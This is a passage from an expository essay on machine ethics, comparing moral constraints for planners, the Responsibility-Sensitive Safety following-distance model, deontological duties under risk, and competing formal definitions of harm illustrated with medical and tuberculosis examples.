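The stricter divine command and the cautious exemplars slow the car by exactly the same amount on every trip. The divine command encoding lists what the car must not do and the exemplars list what it may do, but both leave the same fastest policy. The car's conduct therefore depends on the contents of the lists, and we can infer little about it from the names of the moral theories. In *Morality.js*, the team's software library, the example of divine command theory is a list of three numbered grid squares.

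The last row doesn't fit the definition. An action is permitted if any exemplar took it, so adding exemplars can't reduce the car's options, and the price of morality should fall or stay the same. Svegliato and colleagues report that it rises, which makes sense only if the car had to satisfy the cautious and the avoiding exemplars at once.

The encoding of prima facie duties is the least faithful to its source. The car neglects its duty of "careful operation" if it drives above the speed limit, or at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. With a tolerance of 9, it sometimes speeds on the first road, choosing at random, and drives there at the limit when pedestrian traffic is heavy. It uses this tolerance to save time, whereas Ross would let a duty give way only to a weightier duty. The mathematics is also inconsistent, because the definition adds up penalties at full value but the planner's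 constraint discounts them. At a discount factor of 0.9, neglecting a duty ten steps from now counts about a third as much as neglecting it immediately.

In an older approach that is closer to Ross, programs learn from cases which action "supersedes" another when duties conflict. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes three such programs, including MedEthEx, which gives advice on biomedical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medication. Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, object that models built on fixed frameworks such as Ross's duties often lack the flexibility for ambiguous situations. They instead give each moral objective a probability of taking priority in the circumstances and pick the action with the highest expected utility. This is flexible, but it makes the duties terms in a weighted sum again.

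A user study supports the practical case for constraints. Seven experts in planning and robotics had to make the car obey a rule that it could commit a lesser violation, such as speeding in light pedestrian traffic, at most once on average, and must never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert did this once by editing the reward and once by specifying the duties, penalties and tolerance of a constraint. All the policies made with the constraint obeyed the rule and were optimal for the task, while most of those made by editing the reward were either immoral or needlessly slow. The experts took 24 minutes on average with the constraint and 45 with the reward. However, the sample was small, and the exercise suited the constraint method because "at most once on average" is already a tolerance on an expected total. The optimal policies also committed exactly one violation on average, because an optimiser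 uses the full tolerance whenever a looser one would improve its result.

When no policy satisfies the principle, Svegliato and colleagues call the system "unrealizable" and advise developers to reconsider it. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) instead rank values and use a lower one only to choose between plans that do equally well on the higher ones. The agent can then continue with the least bad plan even when every plan violates some value. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the agent can stop safely, as a drone can at its depot but a car on a motorway cannot.

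### Principles that need other people's interests

The three encodings don't represent anyone except the agent. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, add a model of the people or vehicles whose interests count, which lets them write three further principles as constraints:

- Act utilitarianism: every action must come within a tolerance $\tau$ of the greatest total expected value for the others.
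- The Golden Rule: no action may lower any one agent's expected value by more than $\tau$.
- The veil of ignorance, after John Rawls's idea of choosing without knowing one's own position: when two vehicles differ only in "veiled" features, such as which lane they are in, their expected values may differ by at most $\tau$.

In their test, two lanes of traffic merge into one, and a car with right of way can let another in or drive on. Each time step of waiting costs a vehicle one point. Without ethics the car always drives on. The table gives the tolerances that lead to each kind of behaviour, counting only policies without random choices for the veil:

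| Principle | No policy exists | Always gives way | Sometimes gives way | Never gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | from 3.8 |
| Golden Rule | – | – | below 0.48 | from 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | below 0.50 | – | – | from 0.50 |
| Veil of ignorance, lane hidden | below 1.69 | – | – | from 1.69 |

At a tolerance of 4, every principle permits exactly what the car would have done anyway. The same happens at any tolerance, even zero, if the utilitarian car has no information about how its actions affect others. When Nashed and colleagues replaced that information with a uniform guess, the car never gave way, yet it always satisfied its utilitarian constraint because every action was equally good for others under its model. A certificate that a policy meets its moral constraint therefore shows only that the policy does so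 according to the model used.

### Filters and reasons

A run-time filter checks each action just before the agent carries it out and blocks those that break a rule. Unlike planning, it doesn't need a model of the whole task. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" of 2008 classified actions as required, permitted or prohibited, and other researchers have since applied the idea to eldercare.

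Svegliato and colleagues object that a governor is short-sighted. Suppose a narrow street opens onto crowded squares, and the drone won't have enough battery to turn back once it enters. Entering the street breaks no rule, so the governor allows it, but at the far end every remaining action is prohibited. A planner with the same rule would have rejected the street at the start.

Constraint-based methods can also fail when the agent lacks information. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control* (2019) criticises them for assuming that the agent can observe everything relevant. Under this "closed world assumption", the agent acts as if a person its sensors miss were not there. The same criticism applies to planners that use an ordinary Markov decision process, because they make the same assumption.

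The "deontic filter" in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) uses ranked principles. The agent must choose from the actions that are most permissible under the highest-ranking principle that applies in the current state. An operator can then explain the choice by naming that principle. Some principles leave no permissible action, a situation philosophers call a true moral dilemma, and the filter then needs a fallback.

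*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, starts from the facts that make a principle apply. Its agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge and follows "default rules", which hold unless something overrides them. One rule creates a duty to rescue when a person is in the water, and another creates a duty not to push anyone off when a person is on the bridge. A priority order settles conflicts between the rules. The agent can use a shield that blocks unsafe actions to comply with the prohibition, while a separately trained network carries out the rescue.

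The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders. If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a rule to that effect. The experiments used a program as the judge. They show that the agent can recover a consistent set of rules from feedback, but they did not test feedback from real stakeholders, who may disagree or contradict themselves.

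These designs differ in what an operator can tell a patient whose inhaler came late. With a weighted reward, the operator can cite only the totals. With a planner, the operator can say that every faster policy exceeded a limit, and with a filter, that a particular rule blocked the route over the square. With the reason-based design, the operator can also give the fact behind the rule, that there were people below, and explain that their safety took priority over prompt delivery. This design keeps separate the considerations that Knoks and Slavkovik complained were lost in a sum.

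Dargasz makes the stronger claim that the agent's actions are morally justifiable if its reasoning is sound. In her example, an agent that ranks rescue above not pushing shoves one person off the bridge to save another from drowning, and she calls this arguably sound. Many deontologists would call it wrong because they consider the duty not to harm stricter than the duty to help. Encoding the ranking in the architecture cannot resolve that disagreement.

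### A duty of care in metres

In tort law, the duty of care requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, turns one interpretation of this duty into a constraint on self-driving cars, in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Mobileye wanted a proof of safety because road testing is too slow. To support a claim of one fatal accident per billion hours, a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to its planning software.

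The first of the model's five rules is not to hit anyone from behind. A following distance is safe if the rear car would avoid a collision in a stated worst case: the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates during its response time and only then brakes. The minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B} \right]_+$$

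where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, $b$ is the least braking it must then apply, and $B$ is the front car's hardest braking. The brackets mean that a negative result counts as zero.

Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$ m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes, then another 60.5 metres while stopping from its new speed of 22 m/s. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is $21 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5$ metres. If the rear car must brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to about 36 metres.

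When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking at $b$ or harder within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than $B$ and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed with a theorem-proving program, KeYmaera X, that no collisions occur along the lane.

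The formula assumes that the rear car's $b$ is smaller than the front car's $B$, but this condition appears only in the proof. If a car with excellent brakes ($b = 10$) follows a lorry with poor ones ($B = 5$) and the other numbers are unchanged, the formula gives a gap of 5.2 metres. But the gap shrinks by 8.4 metres before the speeds match, so the car hits the lorry while both are moving. This matters because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves suggest a larger $b$ for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than typical human drivers.

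Most of the moral content is in the parameters. If $B$ had no upper limit, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as standing still and keep 81.5 metres away, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. A small $B$ lets traffic flow but risks a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than expected. Setting $b$ too high is also dangerous. A car that follows at 36 metres but can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road would, in the worst case, hit the stopped car ahead at almost 13 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow.

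*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the model as an obligation not to drive aggressively and a permission to drive assertively, and treats the line between aggressive and assertive driving as a social matter. The permission is important because a car with only a duty of safety could easily fulfil it by staying parked.

The model guarantees that a car which follows the rules will not be responsible for an accident, but not that it will avoid every accident. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. How to divide risk among people when nobody is at fault is a separate problem. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) defines a car as responsible for a collision only if it departed from the policy after the danger began. The guarantee follows from this definition, and a court might define responsibility differently. The same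 paper found that when signals between the cars take time to arrive, the two cars can disagree about when the danger began, and it is no longer obvious that every accident has a moment when the danger began.

### Duties under risk

The safe-distance rule handles uncertainty by assuming a worst case, which works because a car can still drive under that assumption. For many duties, no worst-case assumption leaves the agent a workable option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can prescribe drug A, which will probably relieve a patient's skin complaint, or choose between B and C, one of which will cure him and the other kill him. She cannot tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A, although she knows that B or C would be better. What she ought to do depends on her evidence,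 so a simple duty not to kill is incomplete until someone specifies how much risk of killing it allows.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that absolute duties cannot be satisfactorily extended to cases where the agent is unsure whether an act would violate them. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways a duty could handle this risk. If the duty forbids any risk of a violation, it forbids nearly everything. The divine-command encoding takes this option, so it would permanently ground the drone in a realistic model, where every flight has some tiny chance of killing someone. If the duty applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies. The third option is to forbid acts whose probability of violating the duty exceeds a threshold.

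Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and an agent can perform two acts, each with an independent 4 per cent risk of violating the duty. Each act is permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one violates the duty is $1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84$ per cent, so performing both is forbidden. In Jackson and Smith's own case, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier, and you may shoot a deliberate killer but not someone who has no idea of the danger. If each skier is just likely enough to be guilty, then under the threshold you should shoot the first and you should shoot the second, but you should not shoot both. Huemer says this violates a plausible principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Criminal courts have the same problem on a larger scale. If every defendant they convict has a 4 per cent chance of being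 innocent, a thousand convictions will punish about forty innocent people.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the risks should not be added together. A constraint protects individual people, and each skier faces a 4 per cent chance of dying innocent, while nobody faces the combined 7.84 per cent. This fits well with the idea of a right, and an engineer could implement it by limiting the risk to each person separately, much as Nashed and colleagues' Golden Rule checks each vehicle's loss separately. However, the constraint then takes no account of how many people are exposed, so exposing a thousand people to a 4 per cent risk each is as acceptable as exposing one.

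Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, distinguishes between choices rather than between people. He first derives a probability threshold to answer the objection that any such figure is arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise is better than any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. If it is at least 50 per cent likely that you made the promise, then for every level of value, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach it, and for some levels more likely. Choosing the game would then be unreasonable under any sensible attitude to risk. Below 50 per cent, the argument no longer applies. Tarsney admits that this threshold is far too lax for a judge who may be punishing the innocent, and he leaves room for stricter principles.

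In the skiers case, he holds that duties apply to one choice at a time, so there is no further verdict on the pair. He accepts that this has an odd result, which he treats as a drawback. If you can shoot the skiers separately, you may also kill both with one bullet, because you are still making two choices. If you can only shoot them with one bullet, you face a single choice with the combined risk, and you may not fire.

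Others change how the duty treats probability. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses ignoring sufficiently small chances of wrongdoing. The difficulty returns for an agent that acts often. A drone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone on each flight, for example, has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 flights. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutism can answer the objection with ordinary expected utility theory. Tarsney worries that expected-value approaches, at least when they give duties finite weights, lose most of what made the view deontological.

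A planner can avoid the contradiction by limiting the expected number of violations over a whole policy. If the limit is 0.05 per mission, two acts at 0.04 each come to 0.08, so the planner rules out doing both. Whether each act is permissible then depends on whether the other is done, so Huemer's principle does not apply. But if the drone has taken one such risk in the morning, it must refuse an equally risky and equally urgent flight in the afternoon, or fly with probability one quarter if the planner allows random choices. Someone also has to decide whether the limit covers a mission, a year or a fleet. With a limit per fleet, an operator could double its allowance by registering its drones as two fleets.

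## Harm measured against what would have happened

A limit on how often an agent may harm people needs a definition of harm. The drone's engineers could count injuries, because nearly everyone in the square would otherwise have gone home unhurt. But doctors can't measure the harm a treatment does by counting the deaths that follow it, because many of their patients would have died without treatment.

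### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Four patients in five survive under either treatment, but everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died without it, while some of those killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered on their own. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, but cite no evidence.

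Their definition, counterfactual harm, compares a person with the same person under a default action, which here is no treatment:

$$h = \max(0,\ U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})$$

$U_{\text{actual}}$ is the person's actual utility, and $U_{\text{default}}$ is what it would have been under the default action. Nobody can observe $U_{\text{default}}$, so a causal model supplies probabilities for its possible values, given everything that happened, and $h$ is averaged using those probabilities. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

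Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and suppose that Treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients whether or not they would have recovered untreated. A patient who dies after Treatment 2 would have had an even chance of recovering without it, so the harm to that patient is 0.5. The expected harm before treatment is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.

| | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
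| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ | 0.1 |

Both treatments raise survival by 0.3 over no treatment, and in both rows benefit minus harm is also 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This is because each person's change in utility is counted once, as benefit if it is a gain and as harm if it is a loss. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for equal extra benefit.

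To make the agent more reluctant, they replace its utility with a harm-penalised utility,

$$V = U - \lambda h,$$

where $\lambda$ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent now accepts one more unit of harm only in return for $1 + \lambda$ units of benefit. Treatment 2 is worth $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and Treatment 1 is worth 0.8, so any positive $\lambda$ favours Treatment 1.

However, a large $\lambda$ can make an agent withhold a useful drug. If Treatment 2 is the only medicine available, it scores higher than the 0.5 for no treatment only when $\lambda$ is below 3, so an agent with $\lambda = 10$ would withhold it even though it raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent.

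### What a trial can measure

In a randomised trial of either treatment, 50 per cent of patients would survive without it and 80 per cent with it. The harm is the share of patients who would survive untreated but die when treated. If all the patients who die under treatment would have died anyway, the harm is 0. If they would all have recovered untreated, it is 0.2. The results are therefore consistent with any harm from 0 to 0.2 for each treatment, and can't distinguish the two however many patients are enrolled. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, use the same kind of bounds in a more complicated case, discussed below.

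Extra information can narrow the range. If a blood test identified the patients who would recover untreated, a trial of those patients alone would find no deaths under Treatment 1 and 20 per cent under Treatment 2. Real tests predict less well. Sawant and Stensrud note that such information may tighten the bounds when the outcome is simply survival or death, but it doesn't guarantee an exact figure. A post-mortem may show that the drug killed a patient, but not that the patient would have lived without it.

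Richens and colleagues also prove that counterfactual reasoning is necessary for avoiding harm. They call an objective "factual" if it can be computed from actions and outcomes alone, as ordinary rewards and risk penalties can. Under mild conditions, for every factual objective there is some change of environment after which the objective favours a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent is retrained. An action is needlessly harmful if another action does less harm and is at least as good on average.

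For example, suppose a designer deducts extra points for deaths after Treatment 2, so the agent chooses Treatment 1. If the treatments then exchange mechanisms, so that Treatment 1 is the one that kills, the survival rates stay the same. The retrained agent gets the same data as before and still chooses Treatment 1. An agent that maximises $V$ would switch, but only because the theorem assumes that it has the correct causal model of the new situation. Without that model, it couldn't detect the exchange from survival rates either. The theorem gives a good reason to want causal knowledge, but the agent has to get that knowledge from something other than survival rates.

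### A drug dose and an investment

Richens and colleagues applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model, fitted to randomised trials, that predicts how much each daily dose reduces symptoms, and they used a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg, but with $\lambda = 100$ the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the peak, the average effect hardly changes with the dose, but the expected harm rises steeply. Lowering the dose enough to lose 0.2 per cent of the average effect halved the expected harm, and losing 2 per cent of the effect removed 90 per cent of the harm.

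This trade-off looks very favorable, but it depends on the model's assumption that a patient's random fluctuation in symptoms is the same at every dose. The fluctuation therefore cancels when we compare the patient on the drug with the same patient off it, and only variation in the drug's effect can produce harm. If the fluctuations differed between doses, the calculated harm would be higher. No trial can check this assumption, because no patient can take two doses at once.

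A second example shows how harm differs from risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100, so she has about a one in six chance of losing money. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

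An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, never makes the $10 trade, even though it would make Alice better off whatever happens. If the multiple exceeds about 0.003, the assistant cancels her investment. This assistant penalises the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return, and with enough aversion it makes the $10 trade.

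But harm aversion does not replace ordinary caution about large losses, because $\lambda$ must be high to stop the assistant from multiplying the investment. Multiplying it by 20 has an expected harm of about $158 and raises the average return by $1,900, so the harm-averse assistant still does it until $\lambda$ reaches about 12. With $\lambda = 10$, a level that Richens and colleagues tried for the drug, it would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

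### Choosing the default

Suppose Alice could give Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been happier with them, so if her choice is compared with a default of giving them, she has harmed him. Most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues therefore set the default to not giving them. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default becomes handing them over, so keeping them harms him.

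The same choice arises in medicine. If a doctor neglects to give a standard treatment, the natural comparison is with giving it. A passer-by with no duty of care does no harm by doing nothing, because the natural comparison is with doing nothing. Richens and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, because a question such as "was the treatment effective?" also needs a comparison, but they give no general method for choosing the default. In these cases the choice depends on what people owe one another, so someone has to make a moral judgement before calculating the harm.

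A fixed default isn't always enough. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the basic formula gives zero harm, as it did when a cyclist would have knocked down the drone's pedestrian. Philosophers call this preemption. Richens and colleagues deal with it by measuring harm along selected causal paths. They remove Alice's theft but keep Eve's actual behaviour, which was not stealing. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

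The modeller has to select the paths, however, and two of Richens and colleagues' own examples show that this choice can change the measured harm. In one, a thief takes one of Bob's two dollars, which stops a better thief from taking both. In the other, Alice kills a captive painlessly by shooting him, because his captor is about to torture him to death. The two stories have identical causal equations. Richens and colleagues hold the better thief's behaviour fixed, which gives a harm of 1, but let the captor's vary, which gives 0. They treat these as answers to two different questions about harm. That seems right, but it means that no formula applied to the equations alone can distinguish the theft from the mercy killing.

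### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility $d$ instead of a default action. It is a level of welfare against which to judge the outcome, such as being alive and well. An action harms a person if

- the person's actual utility is below $d$, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

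To test the second condition, one replaces the action with the alternative and may hold any other events fixed as they actually were. This test handles the two thieves without a special rule. If Eve's inaction is held fixed and Alice doesn't steal the clubs, Bob keeps them, so Alice's theft caused his loss. The first condition deals with failures to benefit. If Bob had no reason to expect clubs, his default is to have none, so not getting any doesn't put him below it. A waiter who gets no tip is below his default in the United States but not in countries where people don't usually tip.

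Beckers and colleagues argue that a default action can hide harm. In their example, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, but a very rare allergic reaction leaves the patient far worse off than the illness did. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues consider a similar case and reply that "no treatment" is the better default. That choice gives the right verdict, but the modeller again needs to know the verdict to pick the default.

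The causal account can also show where two people disagree. Suppose a self-driving car detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. Because its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, the car steers into the safety fence itself, injuring him. If Bob's default is to be uninjured, the car harmed him. The manufacturer can reply that staying on course would have injured him more. Beckers and colleagues address this with a stricter category, "strict harm", which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If alerting him counts as a third option and he is right that he could have swerved, the car strictly harmed him, so he and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had.

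Freedom to hold other events fixed can produce implausible results, as Richens and colleagues show with a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Under the test, we can imagine a rescue while still assuming that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. The soldier then lives, so by this test the officer harmed him, even though no choice by the officer could have saved him. The basic counterfactual formula gives the more sensible answer of zero harm. But it fails on the two thieves, where the causal account succeeds, so neither handles both cases unless someone chooses what to hold fixed.

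The accounts also disagree about the two treatments. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, take being cured as the default utility and compare each option with all the others, treating their effects as independent. Every death from Treatment 2 then counts as harm, because the drug killed the patient before the disease could, so 20 per cent of patients are harmed. A patient who dies after Treatment 1 counts as harmed if Treatment 2 would have saved him, so the figure for Treatment 1 is $0.2 \times 0.8$, or 16 per cent.

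They object that with "no treatment" as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so not treating would be preferable to Treatment 2. This is true for an agent that only minimises harm. An agent that maximises $V$ leaves patients untreated only if $\lambda$ exceeds 3, though Richens and colleagues do recommend fairly large values in medicine. On the causal account, leaving everyone untreated harms the 46 per cent of patients who die but whom at least one treatment would have cured. This ranks the options more sensibly, but it makes the harm of Treatment 1 depend on which other treatments are available. If the hospital stops stocking Treatment 2, the harm from Treatment 1 drops from 16 per cent to zero, although its effects on patients are unchanged.

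### Severity, probability and numbers of people

To measure how much harm an action does, Beckers and colleagues take the actual utility $u$, the utility $u'$ that an alternative would have produced, and the default $d$:

$$\text{harm} = \max(0,\ \min(d, u') - u)$$

If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest result among them. Taking the smaller of $d$ and $u'$ ensures that failing to do the impossible does not count as harm. If a customary tip is $20 but the customer has only $5, leaving $5 does the waiter no harm, and leaving $1 harms him by $4.

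Minimising expected harm can lead to a different choice from maximising expected utility. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery gives full health, worth 1, but kills with probability $p$. If the patient is used to the drug and 0.5 is his default, the drug does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of $0.5p$, so an agent that minimises harm chooses the drug. Beckers and colleagues like this result because it avoids gambling when a good enough outcome is certain. But the agent would refuse to operate for any $p$ above zero, even one in a million, because it gives no credit for raising anyone above the default.

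The agent can also replace probabilities with weights that reflect how people treat risk. In one example, driving at the speed limit causes a fatal crash once in a million trips, and driving at 80 per cent of the limit halves that risk. Buyers of driverless cars still prefer the faster car. With utilities of 1 for a quick safe trip, 0.9 for a slower one and −1,000,000 for death, both expected utility and expected harm favour the slower car. If the agent treats a chance of 1 in 2,000,000 as zero, it chooses the faster car, as buyers do.

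This describes the buyers well but is a poor rule for the manufacturer. Across a billion trips, the faster setting would kill about 500 more people, and none of those deaths count under the weighting. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers must consider what is right as well as how people actually decide.

Adding up harm across people raises further problems. Suppose five patients need organs, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by. Beckers and colleagues argue that if everyone's default is to continue in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms no one. But the patients will die without the organs, so leaving Billy alone is harmless only if their default is to die of their illnesses. If their default is to stay alive, as Billy's is, refusing to operate leaves five people below their defaults when another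 available action would have saved them. The formula then gives five harms for refusing and one for operating. The moral conclusion about Billy therefore depends on setting the patients' default lower than Beckers and colleagues did in the case of the two treatments, where the default was being cured even though half of untreated patients die.

A plain sum also leaves out who suffers. Harm to 1,000 people picked at random from a population of 100,000 seems different from the same harm to 1,000 members of one poor minority. The proposed remedy adds a penalty $\alpha$ whenever the average harm to a listed group exceeds the population's average by more than $\beta$. Someone has to list the groups in advance and set $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

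The philosopher Alastair Norcross found a cycle in ordinary judgements of this kind. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches. Five million headaches seem worse than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people take that sort of risk when they drive to buy painkillers. But exposing a city of five million to poison gas with the same risk seems worse than one death, since about five people would die. Beckers and colleagues reply that people underweight the familiar risk of driving and overweight the risk of gas, so they aren't judging the same thing in both cases and there is no cycle.

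### Averages and a cycle in tuberculosis treatment

Some statisticians would avoid individual comparisons altogether. On their definition, interventionist harm, a treatment is harmful if average utility across the population falls when it replaces the existing one. A randomised trial can measure this directly, with no assumptions about what would have happened to each patient. Here are the two treatments under all three definitions:

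| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm, with no treatment as the default | 0 | 10% |
| Causal account, with being cured as the default utility | 16% | 20% |
| Interventionist harm, compared with no treatment | none | none |

Interventionist harm is the same for both treatments, because both raise average survival by the same amount. Alice's theft also causes no interventionist harm if Eve always steals the clubs when Alice doesn't. Supporters of this measure can reply that a patient choosing between the treatments has an 80 per cent chance of living either way.

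Sawant and Stensrud defend interventionist harm with an invented case of latent tuberculosis, the inactive form of the disease. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (cured without side effects) and use the rank as the utility.

| Option | Outcomes, with their ranks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 are cured with some side effects (5) | 3.5 |
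| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3); 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

The three options have equal average outcomes, so switching between them causes no interventionist harm. Sawant and Stensrud then count how many patients would be better or worse off after each switch. Trial results alone give only a range for each count. Between one half and two thirds of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, between one half and two thirds do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, and between two thirds and five sixths do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches when more patients gain than lose would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

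The cycle doesn't come from missing information. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients tend to do better under every option, and every individual outcome is known:

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

(The paper lists an outcome of 6 for the third group under weak antibiotics, but only 3 is consistent with its trial totals.) Each switch in the cycle benefits two thirds of the patients and harms the other third.

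### What a fixed default costs

Sawant and Stensrud count people and ignore how much each person gains or loses. They cite Richens and colleagues as using this definition, but that group's formula does measure the size of a loss. When sizes are included, the cycle disappears. Each switch lowers one third of the patients by two ranks and raises two thirds by one rank, so the expected harm and benefit are both 2/3, and the three options tie.

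More generally, an agent with harm aversion $\lambda$ switches only if average utility rises by more than $\lambda$ times the expected harm, because benefit minus harm equals the gain in average utility. Every switch therefore raises average utility, so no series of switches can lead back to the start. The cycle is a good objection to counting the people harmed, but not to the harm-penalised utility.

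The new problem is that with equal averages and any positive $\lambda$, the agent never switches, so patients keep getting whatever the hospital started with, whether weak antibiotics or no treatment.

Fixing one default for all comparisons removes this dependence on history, since each option then has a single score. If the default is no treatment, then no treatment scores 3.5 and both antibiotics score $3.5 - 2\lambda/3$. The agent leaves everyone untreated however small $\lambda$ is, and one patient in six dies within a year, although nobody dies in that time on either antibiotic. If the default is strong antibiotics, the agent chooses those instead. The default always has zero harm, so an alternative is chosen over it only if its benefit exceeds the default's by more than the penalty for its harm. People who take "first, do no harm" seriously may welcome this when the default is to leave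 the patient alone, but it is harder to defend when the default is what the hospital did last year.

Measuring harm against a fixed default also hides losses between the other options. Patients in the second group do well on strong antibiotics (rank 5) and badly on weak ones (rank 3). Moving them from strong to weak antibiotics lowers their outcome by two ranks, but measured against no treatment (rank 4), the loss is only one rank.

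Interventionist harm avoids these problems, but its ranking of the three options depends on the utility scale. On the rank scale, the step from death to drug-resistant tuberculosis is no bigger than the step from a cure with side effects to a cure without them. If the six outcomes are instead scored 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first, weak ones second and no treatment last. If they are scored 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three options without changing the ranking of outcomes. Counterfactual harm weighted by size also needs a utility scale, so it has this problem as well as the problem of the default.

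The choice between the two definitions should depend on what the designer knows. If the designer has good evidence of how a drug kills and whom, counterfactual harm can give a reason to prefer Treatment 1 that average outcomes do not show. If the only evidence is a trial, a penalty on harm depends largely on what the designer assumed about unobserved outcomes.

### Harm in repeated decisions

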